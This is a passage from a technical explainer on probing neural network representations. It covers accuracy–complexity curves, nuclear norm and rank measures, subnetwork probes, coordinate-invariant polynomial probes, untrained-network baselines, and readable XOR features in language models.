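The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, reduces each curve to one number. Dividing it by the highest complexity allowed puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, A has a hypervolume of 0.80 and B has 0.77. If the sweep continued to rank 20 with the same accuracies, A would still have 0.80 but B would have 0.86. So when curves cross, the ranking can depend on the highest complexity allowed. This is a good reason to follow the paper's advice and publish the curves along with the hypervolumes.

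### Rank, nuclear norm and memorisation

For linear probes, *Pareto Probing* measures complexity in two ways, both based on the probe's weight matrix W. Any matrix acts by picking out a set of perpendicular directions and stretching each by some factor. These factors are its singular values. The rank of W is the number of singular values that are not zero, and the nuclear norm is their sum:

‖W‖\* = σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …

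A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0 has rank 2 and nuclear norm 4. Shrinking the 1 to 0.01 leaves the rank at 2 but lowers the nuclear norm to 3.01.

A researcher can cap the rank by building W from two thin matrices. To control the nuclear norm, the researcher adds it to the training loss:

loss on the labels + λ‖W‖\*

A larger λ gives a simpler probe. The cap prevents the probe from learning some functions, whereas the penalty only discourages them. The nuclear norm can vary continuously, so it gives a smoother curve than rank, which has at most 17 nonzero values for a probe with 17 labels.

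Neither measure applies directly to an MLP, which has several weight matrices. For MLPs, the experiments measured complexity by how well a probe can memorise. Each probe was trained on data whose labels had been shuffled among all the words, and its accuracy on that same data was its complexity. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, by contrast, every occurrence of a word keeps the same random label, and the probe is scored on held-out sentences. A stricter version of the memorisation test also shuffles the words, so that the probe can't use the structure of real sentences to memorise the labels. In English, this made the probes for one task much worse at memorising.

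### Why one-hot codes beat BERT

In the first experiments, probes were trained either to label parts of speech or to name the grammatical relation between two words given as linked. The languages were Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. For each combination of language, task and representation, the researchers trained 100 linear probes and 50 MLPs with up to five hidden layers.

They compared BERT with fastText's fixed word vectors, random vectors, and one-hot codes. A one-hot code has one position for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the position of the word it represents and 0 everywhere else, so it identifies the word and holds no other information.

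The one-hot codes gave the best accuracy in every language when the nuclear norm had to be very small. For English parts of speech, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, gave the best accuracy with complex probes. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, either the one-hot codes or fastText beat BERT at every nuclear norm. A researcher who cared only about simplicity would have to conclude that one-hot codes, which only identify each word, contain more grammatical information than BERT's activations.

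The paper's explanation is that word identity nearly solves these tasks, and a very simple probe can use little else. A lookup table that gives each word its most common tag in the training data, and unseen words the most common tag overall, got 86% of English parts of speech right. Across the five languages, it scored 72% to 87%. For grammatical relations, a similar table scored 58% to 68%.

The experimental setup also favoured the one-hot codes, because training adjusted their word vectors along with the probe while the other representations stayed fixed. The nuclear norm measures only the probe's matrix W, so it doesn't count what is learned in the word vectors. For example, doubling every word vector and halving W halves the measured complexity without changing the predictions.

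The hypervolumes fit this suspicion. For Basque parts of speech, the one-hot codes had a hypervolume of 0.84 and the random vectors 0.58 when complexity was measured by the nuclear norm. When it was measured by memorisation, the one-hot codes had 0.57 and the random vectors 0.63. Adjustable word vectors should make shuffled labels easier to memorise, so memorisation would count at least some of what the nuclear norm leaves out. Part of the reversal may also be due to the probes, which were linear for the nuclear norm and MLPs for memorisation.

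The choice of measure affected the comparison between BERT and fastText too. These are the hypervolumes for parts of speech:

| Language | Nuclear norm: BERT | Nuclear norm: fastText | Rank: BERT | Rank: fastText | Memorisation: BERT | Memorisation: fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
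| Marathi | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

BERT leads in two languages by nuclear norm and in four by rank. Only English and Turkish have the same winner under all three measures.

Nuclear norm and rank may disagree partly because the nuclear norm depends on the size of the activations. If one network's activations are ten times as large as another's but otherwise identical, a probe needs weights only a tenth as large to make the same predictions, so its nuclear norm is a tenth as large but its rank is the same. A difference in scale could therefore explain why, for English grammatical relations, RoBERTa was well behind BERT by nuclear norm (0.79 against 0.87) but level with it by rank (0.85 for both).

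### A harder task

MLPs that could memorise little predicted parts of speech about as accurately as those that could memorise a lot, so the accuracy curves were nearly flat. *Pareto Probing* took this as a sign that the task was too easy, and then tested full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find each word's grammatical head.

The probe was a simplified version of a standard parser, without the component that carries information from word to word. It passes each word's activations through two MLPs, one for the word's role as the head of a link and one for its role as the dependent. It then scores every pair of words with a bilinear formula and applies a softmax to choose each word's head. For the memorisation test, the researchers shuffled the correct heads within each sentence. The hypervolumes were:

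| Language | One-hot | Random vectors | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

In English, BERT's lead over fastText grew from 0.04 on parts of speech to 0.17 on the harder task. BERT also led clearly in Basque and Finnish and slightly in Turkish, but trailed slightly in Marathi. Accuracy now rose with probe complexity, as expected for a task that a lookup table can't solve. But very simple linear probes still did best with one-hot codes, so the harder task distinguished the representations only when the probes had enough capacity to learn it.

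BERT does better than fastText on parsing because which words are linked depends on the rest of the sentence. FastText gives both occurrences of "the" in a sentence the same vector, so a probe trained on its vectors can't tell which "the" belongs to which noun. But the comparison doesn't show how much grammar BERT has learned, because BERT's activations also contain information about word order, which fastText's vectors lack, and a probe could use word order to link neighbouring words. A fairer baseline would include word order but no learned grammar.

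### Pruning the network instead of adding a probe

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) included a baseline close to this one in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, which tests a different kind of probe. They looked for a part of BERT that already does the task, instead of adding a model on top. They multiplied BERT's weights by masks, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and used gradient descent to push each mask towards 0 or 1. A penalty on masks above zero encouraged the search to delete weights. A small trained output layer turned the final activations into labels. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method changes the network: it deletes some weights and leaves the rest at their original values.

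They compared this subnetwork probe with an MLP that had one hidden layer and took BERT's final activations as input. They ran both probes on the original BERT, on a copy with random weights in every layer above the input embeddings (the "reset encoder"), and on a copy with random weights throughout. They scored part-of-speech tagging by accuracy, parsing by the share of words assigned the correct head word and relation, and named entity recognition by F1, which combines precision and recall.

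| Task | Probe | Original BERT | Reset encoder | All weights reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing | MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Named entities | MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The subnetwork probe scored higher than the MLP on the original BERT in all three tasks. It also had a wider gap between the original BERT and the random networks in every case. In parsing, its gap to the reset encoder was 32.6 points, compared with 22.6 for the MLP. Cao and colleagues describe the subnetwork probe as less able to learn a task by itself, because it scored lower on the random networks. Its scores were lower for named entities, but for parts of speech it scored higher than the MLP on both random networks,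 and for parsing the two scored the same on the reset encoder.

Pruning weights is itself a way of learning. On the reset encoder, pruning reached 87.5% on parts of speech, slightly more than the 86.5% that Cao and colleagues got by retraining all the weights. In parsing, where the input words are less informative, pruning scored 54.3 and full retraining 79.1. Pruning thus seems less able than ordinary training to learn a difficult task from random weights.

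To draw an accuracy–complexity curve, they measured each probe's complexity as the number of bits needed to send it. A mask takes one bit, since it either keeps or deletes its part of the network. They varied the number of masks by grouping weights to share a mask. By their count, BERT has 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights, so one mask per matrix takes 72 bits, one per neuron takes about 55,000, and one per weight takes about 42 million. For the MLP probe, they varied the rank of the hidden layer from 1 to 768 and counted each weight as anything from 1 to 32 bits. The subnetwork probe was more accurate than the MLP at every number of bits, even when each MLP weight counted as only 1 bit. For parts of speech and parsing, the subnetwork probe still did well with 72 bits, while the MLP's accuracy dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits.

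The figure of 72 bits leaves out the trained output layer, which has about 13,000 weights for 17 parts of speech. If no masks delete anything, the subnetwork probe for parts of speech is a linear probe on BERT's last layer, so its score at 72 bits may largely reflect what a linear probe can read there. In the low-rank MLP, by contrast, everything has to pass through a narrow hidden layer before reaching the same output layer. At rank 1, the hidden layer computes a single number from the activations, and a normalisation step then removes everything except its sign, so the output layer can tell only two kinds of word apart. The MLP's accuracy collapses at low complexity partly because of this design. The scores in the table don't have this problem because they come from full-rank MLPs.

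Pruning also shows which layers hold the weights a task uses. Cao and colleagues deleted as many of BERT's weights as they could while staying within 10% of the accuracy of full retraining. The surviving weights for parts of speech were in the lowest layers, those for parsing were higher up, and those for named entities were higher still. In the reset encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers.

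### Probes that don't depend on coordinates

The nuclear norm's dependence on scale is one example of how a probe's results can depend on the activations' coordinate system. Training could have produced a different coordinate system without changing what the network does. Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should give the same results in every such system, and they work out which families do.

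Their argument starts with two language models that give the same scores to every possible next token on every input. Each model computes these scores by multiplying its final activations by a readout matrix, which has one row of weights per token. Write h and R for the activations and matrix of one model, and h′ and R′ for those of the other. Then for every input

R′h′ = Rh

Suppose both models have d final activations and that d of the rows of R′ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Keep those rows of R′ and the same rows of R, and call the resulting square matrices R′₀ and R₀. Because its rows are independent, R′₀ has an inverse, and

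h′ = (R′₀)⁻¹R₀h = Gh

The matrix G is the same for every input, and it is invertible if R also has d independent rows and the activations h span d dimensions. Each model's final activations are then a stretched, rotated or mixed copy of the other's.

Language models turn their scores into probabilities with a softmax, which ignores any amount added to all the scores at once. Comparing the differences between tokens' scores removes that amount, and the same proof goes through. If the readout also adds a constant for each token, the activations can shift by a fixed list of numbers b, because the constants can compensate. The general relation is

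h′ = Gh + b

which is called an affine map. Lee and Kondor also prove a version for models that agree only approximately. If the two models' scores differ by ε on average (as a root mean square), the activations follow a linear map to within ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of one model's readout matrix.

Suppose a probe f reads a feature from h. A second probe that undoes the affine map and then applies f gives the same results on h′. If the family of probes contains f but not this second probe, the feature will count as accessible in one model and inaccessible in the other, even though the two models behave identically. Linear probes avoid this problem because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

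This requirement alone allows very powerful families, such as the set of all continuous functions. To keep probes simple, Lee and Kondor add that the family must be a finite-dimensional linear space. Such a family consists of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. For linear probes, the list is the d activations and the constant 1. Lee and Kondor prove that, apart from the family containing only zero, the only families of continuous scores that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, degree 2 adds all products of two activations, and so on.

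The case of a single activation x shows why functions other than polynomials fail. If a family contains eˣ, stretching x means that it must also contain e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so no finite list of functions can produce them all as weighted sums. The function g used in MLPs fails when x is shifted, because g(x), g(x − 1), g(x − 2) and so on each bend at a different point. A polynomial keeps the same degree when x is stretched or shifted. For example, shifting x² by 1 gives x² + 2x + 1, which is still of degree 2.

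The same example shows why the family must contain every polynomial up to its degree. The shift added 2x + 1 to x², so a family with x² also needs x and 1. With two activations, replacing x₁ with x₁ + x₂ turns x₁² into x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², so the family also needs x₁x₂ and x₂². The full proof similarly uses shifts to show that the family contains the derivatives of its members. This limits the family to polynomials multiplied by exponentials, and stretching then rules out the exponentials.

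### The cost of degree 2, and a cheaper version

A polynomial of degree ℓ in d activations has (d + ℓ)!/(d! ℓ!) coefficients. For degree 2 this is (d + 2)(d + 1)/2, so a quadratic probe on a model with 4,096 activations per layer, such as Mistral-7B, has 8,394,753 coefficients, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. On the smallest Pythia model, with 512 activations, Lee and Kondor took 44 minutes to fit a full quadratic probe for whether a word is singular or plural. A linear probe took 38 seconds and was just as accurate. At 768 activations, fitting the quadratic probe exceeded their compute limit.

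Keeping only a few of the products would make the probe smaller, but the result would depend on the coordinates, because changing them can turn one product into several, as when x₁² became three terms. Lee and Kondor tested this with an artificial feature in 64 dimensions and 20 random affine maps. After each map, they could rewrite the full quadratic probe to give the same scores to within rounding error. A probe restricted to the same 50 products before and after each map failed in the new coordinates, with an average R² of −18.3.

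Their remedy is to limit the rank instead. A degree-2 probe of rank 1 multiplies two weighted sums of the activations and adds a linear probe:

f(h) = α(⟨u, h⟩ + s)(⟨v, h⟩ + t) + ⟨w, h⟩ + c

Here u, v and w are lists of weights, and α, s, t and c are single numbers. A rank-R probe adds up R such products. An affine map turns each weighted sum into another weighted sum plus a constant, so the rank stays the same. With 4,096 activations, a rank-1 probe has 12,292 coefficients, about three times as many as a linear probe. To test how much accuracy limiting the rank loses, the researchers hid the width and height of random rectangles in lists of 64 numbers and trained probes to predict the area. The linear probe had an R² of 0.853, the rank-1 probe 0.984 with 196 coefficients, and the full quadratic 1.000 with 2,145.

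The rank-1 probe also produced their largest gains on real text, in the subject–verb agreement task described earlier. The word-level scores in that task came from 30 linear probes for simple grammatical properties such as number, tense and part of speech. Applying these to both words gave 60 scores per pair, and they then fitted three kinds of probe to those scores. The AUROCs were:

| Pythia model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank 1 | Gain, rank 1 over linear (points) |
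|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 |

The full quadratic probe can represent every rank-1 probe, but it was less accurate because it overfitted. It had 1,830 features and 4,000 training pairs, and its training accuracy was at least 0.995. A plot of accuracy against raw capacity would therefore fall at the highest capacities.

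These gains apply to a feature chosen because it is a product of two simpler ones, and to probes that started from scores in which number was already isolated. Probes on the raw activations did worse than the linear probe on the scores. A linear probe on the raw activations reached 0.636 to 0.677, and one with added products reached 0.694 to 0.723. But the added products paired each of the subject's activations with the verb's activation in the same position, so they depend on the choice of coordinates, which is a problem according to the theory. The comparison did not include a rank-1 probe on the raw activations. Degree 2 mattered little for features that are less like XOR. It added 0.2 to 2.0 points for combinations such as "singular noun that is the subject of its sentence", and degree 3 added at most 0.1 more.

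### How far the argument reaches

The proof covers only the activations that the readout matrix multiplies, while most probing concerns earlier layers. Lee and Kondor themselves used the middle layer of Pythia for most of their experiments. Two models with identical outputs need not have affinely related middle layers. Suppose both output a XOR b, but the first has computed the product ab by the middle layer and the second computes it later. Their middle activations are (a, b, ab) and (a, b), and no affine map takes (a, b) to (a, b, ab). A linear probe can read XOR from the first model's middle layer but not the second's, and a researcher would want the probe to detect that difference. Lee and Kondor accept that middle layers may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries, which could allow other families of probes.

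The argument also gives less reason to reject MLPs than it may appear to. An affine map can be absorbed into an MLP's first layer:

W₁(Gh + b) + c = (W₁G)h + (W₁b + c)

The number of hidden units doesn't change, so the family of MLPs with a given width is as stable as the family of linear probes. The theorem excludes it only because it isn't a linear space: the sum of two MLPs with ten hidden units each generally needs twenty. Low-rank quadratic probes aren't a linear space either, since the sum of two rank-1 probes generally has rank 2, but they lie inside a finite-dimensional one, the space of all quadratics. No finite-dimensional space contains all the MLPs of a given width. Whether that matters depends on how one defines simplicity. With 4,096 activations, an MLP with two hidden units has 8,197 weights and constants, fewer than a rank-1 quadratic and about a thousandth as many as the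 full quadratic, which the theorem allows.

Unreliable training may be a better argument against MLPs. Lee and Kondor took the 29 directions in Pythia's activations that their simple grammatical probes could respond to, changed the coordinates at random 20 times and retrained several probes each time. Across coordinate systems, the standard deviation of AUROC was 0.001 for the rank-1 probe, 0.004 for the full quadratic and 0.19 for an MLP of similar size. The MLP family contains an equivalent probe in every coordinate system, but training often failed to find it. The rank-1 probes are also hard to train, but Lee and Kondor started each one from 30 to 50 random points and kept the best, which probably contributed to its stability.

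Even linear probes lose their invariance once training penalises large weights. If one model stores a feature at a tenth of the scale used by another, a probe needs a weight ten times as large to read it, which makes a penalty on squared weights a hundred times larger. The penalised probe may then find the feature in one model and miss it in the other. The nuclear norm has the same defect, but rank does not, because multiplying a probe's matrix by an invertible matrix never changes its rank. The effect can be small. The linear probes in the Pythia test were trained with a weight penalty, and their AUROC varied by only 0.0008. The effect will be larger when a feature lies along a direction in which the activations hardly vary.

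Polynomial degree is a coordinate-free scale for the horizontal axis of an accuracy–complexity curve, with rank providing smaller steps between degrees. The curve's shape depends on the probe's input. Lee and Kondor gave two Pythia models sentences stating whether each of three things, A, B and C, was true, and trained a linear probe to read each truth value. They then fitted polynomials to the three probe scores. At every layer they tested, "A and B" needed degree 1, "A XOR B" degree 2, and the XOR of all three degree 3. They conclude that the degree depends on the task and not on the layer. This follows from the design, because the polynomials received only the three scores. If Pythia had computed "A XOR B" and stored it in a direction of its own, these polynomials could not have used it. Fitting polynomials to the full activations would test for such a direction, since the degree needed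 for XOR would drop from 2 to 1 at the layer where the model computed it.

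## Untrained networks and features nobody trained for

A layer can make a feature easier to read, for example by lowering the polynomial degree that a probe needs. A layer with random weights can do this too, because it also transforms its input. To find how much of a probe's score is due to training, researchers run the same probe on a network with the same architecture and random weights. This untrained-network baseline measures how readable the architecture and the input make the feature without training.

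### The gap depends on the probe's data

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) applied the baseline to LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and update an internal state as they go. They trained some LSTMs to predict words, translate or reproduce their input, and left others untrained. They then trained MLP probes with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech and, as a separate task, its "supertag". The 1,327 supertags describe how a word combines with its neighbours and nearly determine the sentence's grammatical structure.

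Zhang and Bowman note that Conneau and colleagues had already compared their sentence encoders with untrained LSTMs. Reservoir computing, an older method, also trains only a readout on top of a fixed random network.

Zhang and Bowman found that the gap between trained and untrained networks depends on how many labels the probe is trained on. The table gives accuracies for the first layer of an untrained LSTM, the better layer of their largest language model, and a lookup table that assigns each word its most common tag.

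| Task | Share of labelled data | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) | Lookup table (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 93.7 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 90.5 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| Supertag | 100% | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| Supertag | 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| Supertag | 1% | 60.9 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

For parts of speech, training the network raises probe accuracy by 3.2 points when the probe gets all the labels and by 20.3 points when it gets 1% of them. With 1%, a probe on the untrained network does worse than the lookup table. Accuracy measured with a large dataset can therefore hide most of the effect of training. An online codelength would show this effect because slow learning lengthens the code.

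Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on untrained networks recognise the neighbouring words and memorise which tags go with which combinations, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained probes to identify which of about 1,000 fairly common words appeared a few positions away. Probes on untrained networks did better than those on any trained network. This fits their explanation, but it shows only that the tagging probes had access to the word identities, which they may have used in some other way.

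The untrained baseline also matters when comparing layers. Probes on the untrained LSTM predicted parts of speech more accurately from the first layer (93.7%) than from the second (90.5%), and most of the trained LSTMs showed the same pattern. The architecture alone produces this difference, so a researcher who looked only at trained networks might wrongly attribute it to training.

The result also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. If the word vectors keep their trained values, as in Hewitt and Liang's baseline, the score still reflects any information that training put into them.

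### Why random features can be enough

Untrained networks can do well even with linear probes, which seem too weak to compute much themselves. Take the bits a and b again, whose XOR a linear probe can't read. Add one hidden unit with arbitrary weights:

y = g(0.7a + 0.4b − 0.5)

Its output is 0.2 when only a is 1, 0.6 when both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. So

a XOR b = 2a + b − 5y

and a linear probe on (a, b, y) scores 100%. Nobody trained the unit to compute XOR. Almost any unit that bends somewhere among the four inputs would have worked, with different probe weights.

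Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a general version of this argument. Imagine a huge pool of random functions of the input, from which an untrained network draws d at random. Many smooth features can be written as an average over the whole pool, in which each function's output is multiplied by its own coefficient. A linear probe can give the d functions it has those same coefficients, divided by d. It then estimates the average from a sample, as a pollster does, and its expected squared error is at most

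K²R²/d

Here K is the largest output any of the functions can have, and R measures how large the coefficients must be. If K is 1 and R is 5, the bound is 0.025 for 1,000 random functions and 0.0025 for 10,000.

The guarantee is weaker for features that change abruptly or depend on intricate combinations of inputs, because they have a large R or can't be written as such an average. It also applies only to the best possible linear probe, while a real probe needs enough examples to find the right weights. Within those limits, a wide enough random network makes every suitably smooth feature linearly readable, so a linear probe's success can be as uninformative as an MLP probe's.

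To find how wide an untrained network must be for a linear probe to recover features from it, Kutluozen and colleagues built a simulation with two features, each a random number between −1 and 1. They encoded the two numbers nonlinearly with 256 fixed random cosine functions and fed the result to a network with one hidden layer. They trained linear probes to recover the original numbers from the network's output. With random weights, the probes' R² was close to 1 once the network was about 100 units wide. Beyond that width, probe scores were indistinguishable between the random network and one trained to output the two numbers.

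### Reverse predictivity and its companions

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests of how much of the representation a set of features accounts for. One extreme is what they call a linear world model, in which a linear function of the features determines most of the variation in the activations. The other is a rich random code, in which the features are readable but most of the variation is unrelated to them.

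The first test, reverse predictivity, turns the probe around. It predicts the activations h from the features z with the best linear formula Wz + μ, and measures the share of the activations' variance that this explains:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − Wz − μ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

Suppose the activations hold two features, each in its own direction, plus 1,000 unrelated directions that vary by the same amount. An ordinary (forward) probe recovers both features perfectly. The reverse R², which measures how well the features predict the activations, is only 2/1,002, or about 0.002.

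Even a perfect linear code can have a reverse R² below 1, because two features can account for at most two directions of variation in the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also compute a ceiling from the activations' principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. With r independent features, the reverse R² can't exceed the share of variance in the top r components.

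The second test, spectral concentration, checks whether those top r components are linear functions of the features. It rescales the components to equal variance and averages the share of each that the features explain. The third test, transfer, checks whether a probe trained under one condition still works under another. In the simulation, the probe was trained on points near the centre of the square of possible values and tested on points farther out.

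At a width of 1,024 units, the results were:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | near 1 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Weight decay raises the reverse R² because reading a feature from a direction along which activations hardly vary takes large weights. Penalising those weights favours networks in which the features account for more of the variance. The network trained without weight decay output the two numbers just as accurately, so reverse predictivity partly reflects how a network was trained.

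The random network's top two components accounted for only about 25% of its variance, which limits the reverse R² to about 0.25. Its score of 0.2 is roughly 80% of that maximum, so the random network looks much more like a linear world model than the raw figure suggests. Even random activations were bound to depend on the two features, because nothing else varied in the simulation.

### Where trained vision models fall

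To test real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Wild West. Each scene contained four people and two animals, and the features were their 12 position coordinates. They tested DINOv3, a family of image models trained without labels, and four other models. Each cell gives the result for the trained network, then for the same network with random weights. The last column is the correlation between predicted and true positions when the probe was trained on one style and tested on the other.

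| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
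| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

In each of the first six models, which are all transformers, training raised the reverse R² by a factor of about seven or more, but the positions still accounted for well under half of the variance that they could have. The trained networks fall between the two extremes, which is unsurprising because nobody trained them to devote their activations to the cartoon dolphins' positions.

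As the theory predicts, forward R² for the random DINOv3 networks rises with the width of the activations, from 0.45 at 384 numbers to 0.66 at 768 and 0.74 at 1,024. Training's apparent contribution shrinks from 0.41 to 0.17 over the same range. The large model also has more layers than the others, so width may not be the only cause. For ResNet-50, an older design, a linear probe read the positions slightly better from the random network than from the trained one.

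The baseline also depends on how the probe is trained. In a first round of tests on DINOv3 base, Kutluozen and colleagues used the same weight penalty for every probe, and the random network's forward R² was 0.33. When they tuned the penalty for each network, it doubled to 0.66, while the trained network's score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The random networks' activations had 14 to 29 times less variance, so their probes needed larger weights and the fixed penalty lowered their scores more. Using a fixed penalty can therefore overstate what training contributed.

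Reverse predictivity can also be high in an untrained network. On dSprites, a set of images that each show one simple shape, the reverse R² was 0.61 for a random DINOv3 and 0.09 for the trained one. On 3D Shapes, a similar set, it was 0.67 and 0.11. When an image contains a single object on a plain background, the object's position and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels, and so also in the activations of a random network that stay close to the pixels. The raw pixels of 3D Shapes had a reverse R² of 0.84. Changing how the features were coded as numbers reversed which network scored higher for two of six combinations of model and dataset. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, the trained networks again scored higher, reaching 28% to 36% of their ceiling compared with 7% to 11% for random ones.

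Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a feature encoded faithfully on a curved surface also scores low, because the reverse formula is linear. For example, the pair (cos θ, sin θ) determines the angle θ exactly. If the activations contain only this pair and all angles are equally common, the best linear formula for predicting the pair from θ has an R² of only 0.30, and a forward linear probe for θ reaches 0.61. Reverse predictivity also undercounts features that are rarely active or lie along directions with little variance, including many features in superposition. A low value rules out a linear world model of the chosen features, but the network may still have learned those features and may use them.

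### XORs of unrelated features

Random layers can make features readable by accident, and trained language models seem to contain many features that nobody would expect training to produce. *Compressed Computation* discusses Sam Marks's 2024 finding that linear probes can often recover the XOR of two unrelated features.

Marks ran LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model, on true and false statements about which country a city is in, together with their negations. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks trained linear probes on the layer 14 activations at each statement's final full stop. The probes could recover which name began the statement, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. They could also recover almost perfectly the XOR of the name and "not", meaning whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared, although there is no obvious reason for a language model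 to compute this.

A probe that only detected "Alice or not" would be right in three of the four cases, so the baseline is 75% rather than 50%. To rule out a leak from the simpler features, Marks subtracted the average activations of the negated statements from those of each negated statement, and did the same for the non-negated statements using their own average. A linear probe could then no longer detect whether a statement contained "not", but it could still read the XORs involving "not". In another test, random text ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", and the XOR of those two choices was also readable.

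For comparison with an untrained network, Marks also probed a copy of LLaMA with the numbers shuffled within each weight matrix. Probes could still read the name and "not", because each word still had its own distinctive vector, but they could not read the XOR of the two any better than the 75% baseline. Training seemed to have made the XOR readable, unlike in the vision experiments.

Attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. One researcher prefixed product reviews with the same two names and ran them through another model. Probes identified the name and the review's sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but reached at most 75% on their XOR. Others found that XOR accuracy in the smallest Pythia model rose above 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. It is therefore too strong to claim that language models linearly represent the XOR of any two features they represent,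 though they do so for several unlikely pairs.

### By-product or useful computation

One explanation is that XORs are useful. If a, b and a XOR b are all linearly readable, later layers can compute any yes-or-no function of a and b with a single weighted sum. Computing many combinations in early layers might help, since any of them could turn out to matter later. Some XORs also have a natural meaning. A statement that a city is not in a country is true exactly when the two don't match, so whether they match is, up to a flip, the XOR of "true" and "not", which a language model plausibly computes. The XOR of "true" and "banana" is much harder to explain this way.

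Alternatively, XORs may be a by-product of other computation. A network may compute feature a slightly differently when feature b is present, for instance because the two compete for the same attention heads. A linear probe can use any consistent difference of this kind to recover the XOR. A network might also compute many useful features that happen to correlate with "a and b". If a probe can recover the product ab from those features, it can recover the XOR too. The shuffled LLaMA result is evidence against the idea that any stack of nonlinear layers makes XORs recoverable, but not against these two explanations, which require the network to perform useful computation.

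Both explanations suggest that XORs of many features should be rare or faint, because useful combinations of many features are uncommon and accidental traces of them should weaken as more features are involved. This matters because a hundred yes-or-no features have 4,950 pairwise XORs but about 10³⁰ XORs of any number of features, far more than a network could learn to track.

### What this means for probes on new data

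Linear probes can fail in an unusual way when a network has a direction for the XOR of two features. Suppose a probe for a is trained on data in which b is always 0. On that data a and a XOR b are identical, so the probe can use either direction. If the activations vary equally along both, it gives them equal weight. When b becomes 1, a XOR b flips, the two contributions cancel, and the probe does no better than guessing. The same would happen for any b that was constant in training, even one unrelated to the task.

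In practice, linear probes often do work on new kinds of data. One reason may be that ordinary features vary more strongly than XORs. Suppose the activations vary s times as much along the direction for a as along the one for a XOR b. A probe with a light penalty on squared weights then gives the two directions weights in the ratio s to 1. Each direction contributes its weight times its size to the score, so the contributions are in the ratio s² to 1. When b changes, the XOR contribution changes sign, and the total falls from s² + 1 to s² − 1. With s = 2, the probe keeps three fifths of its margin and still classifies every clean example correctly.

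Marks's data fit this account. "Not" and the name appeared in the first and third principal components of the activations, while their XOR appeared only from about the seventh onward. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred badly to negated ones. This may be because the match between city and country, which makes an ordinary statement true and a negated one false, is itself a strong feature. Including both values of b in the training data removes the ambiguity, but a researcher has to know which features to vary.

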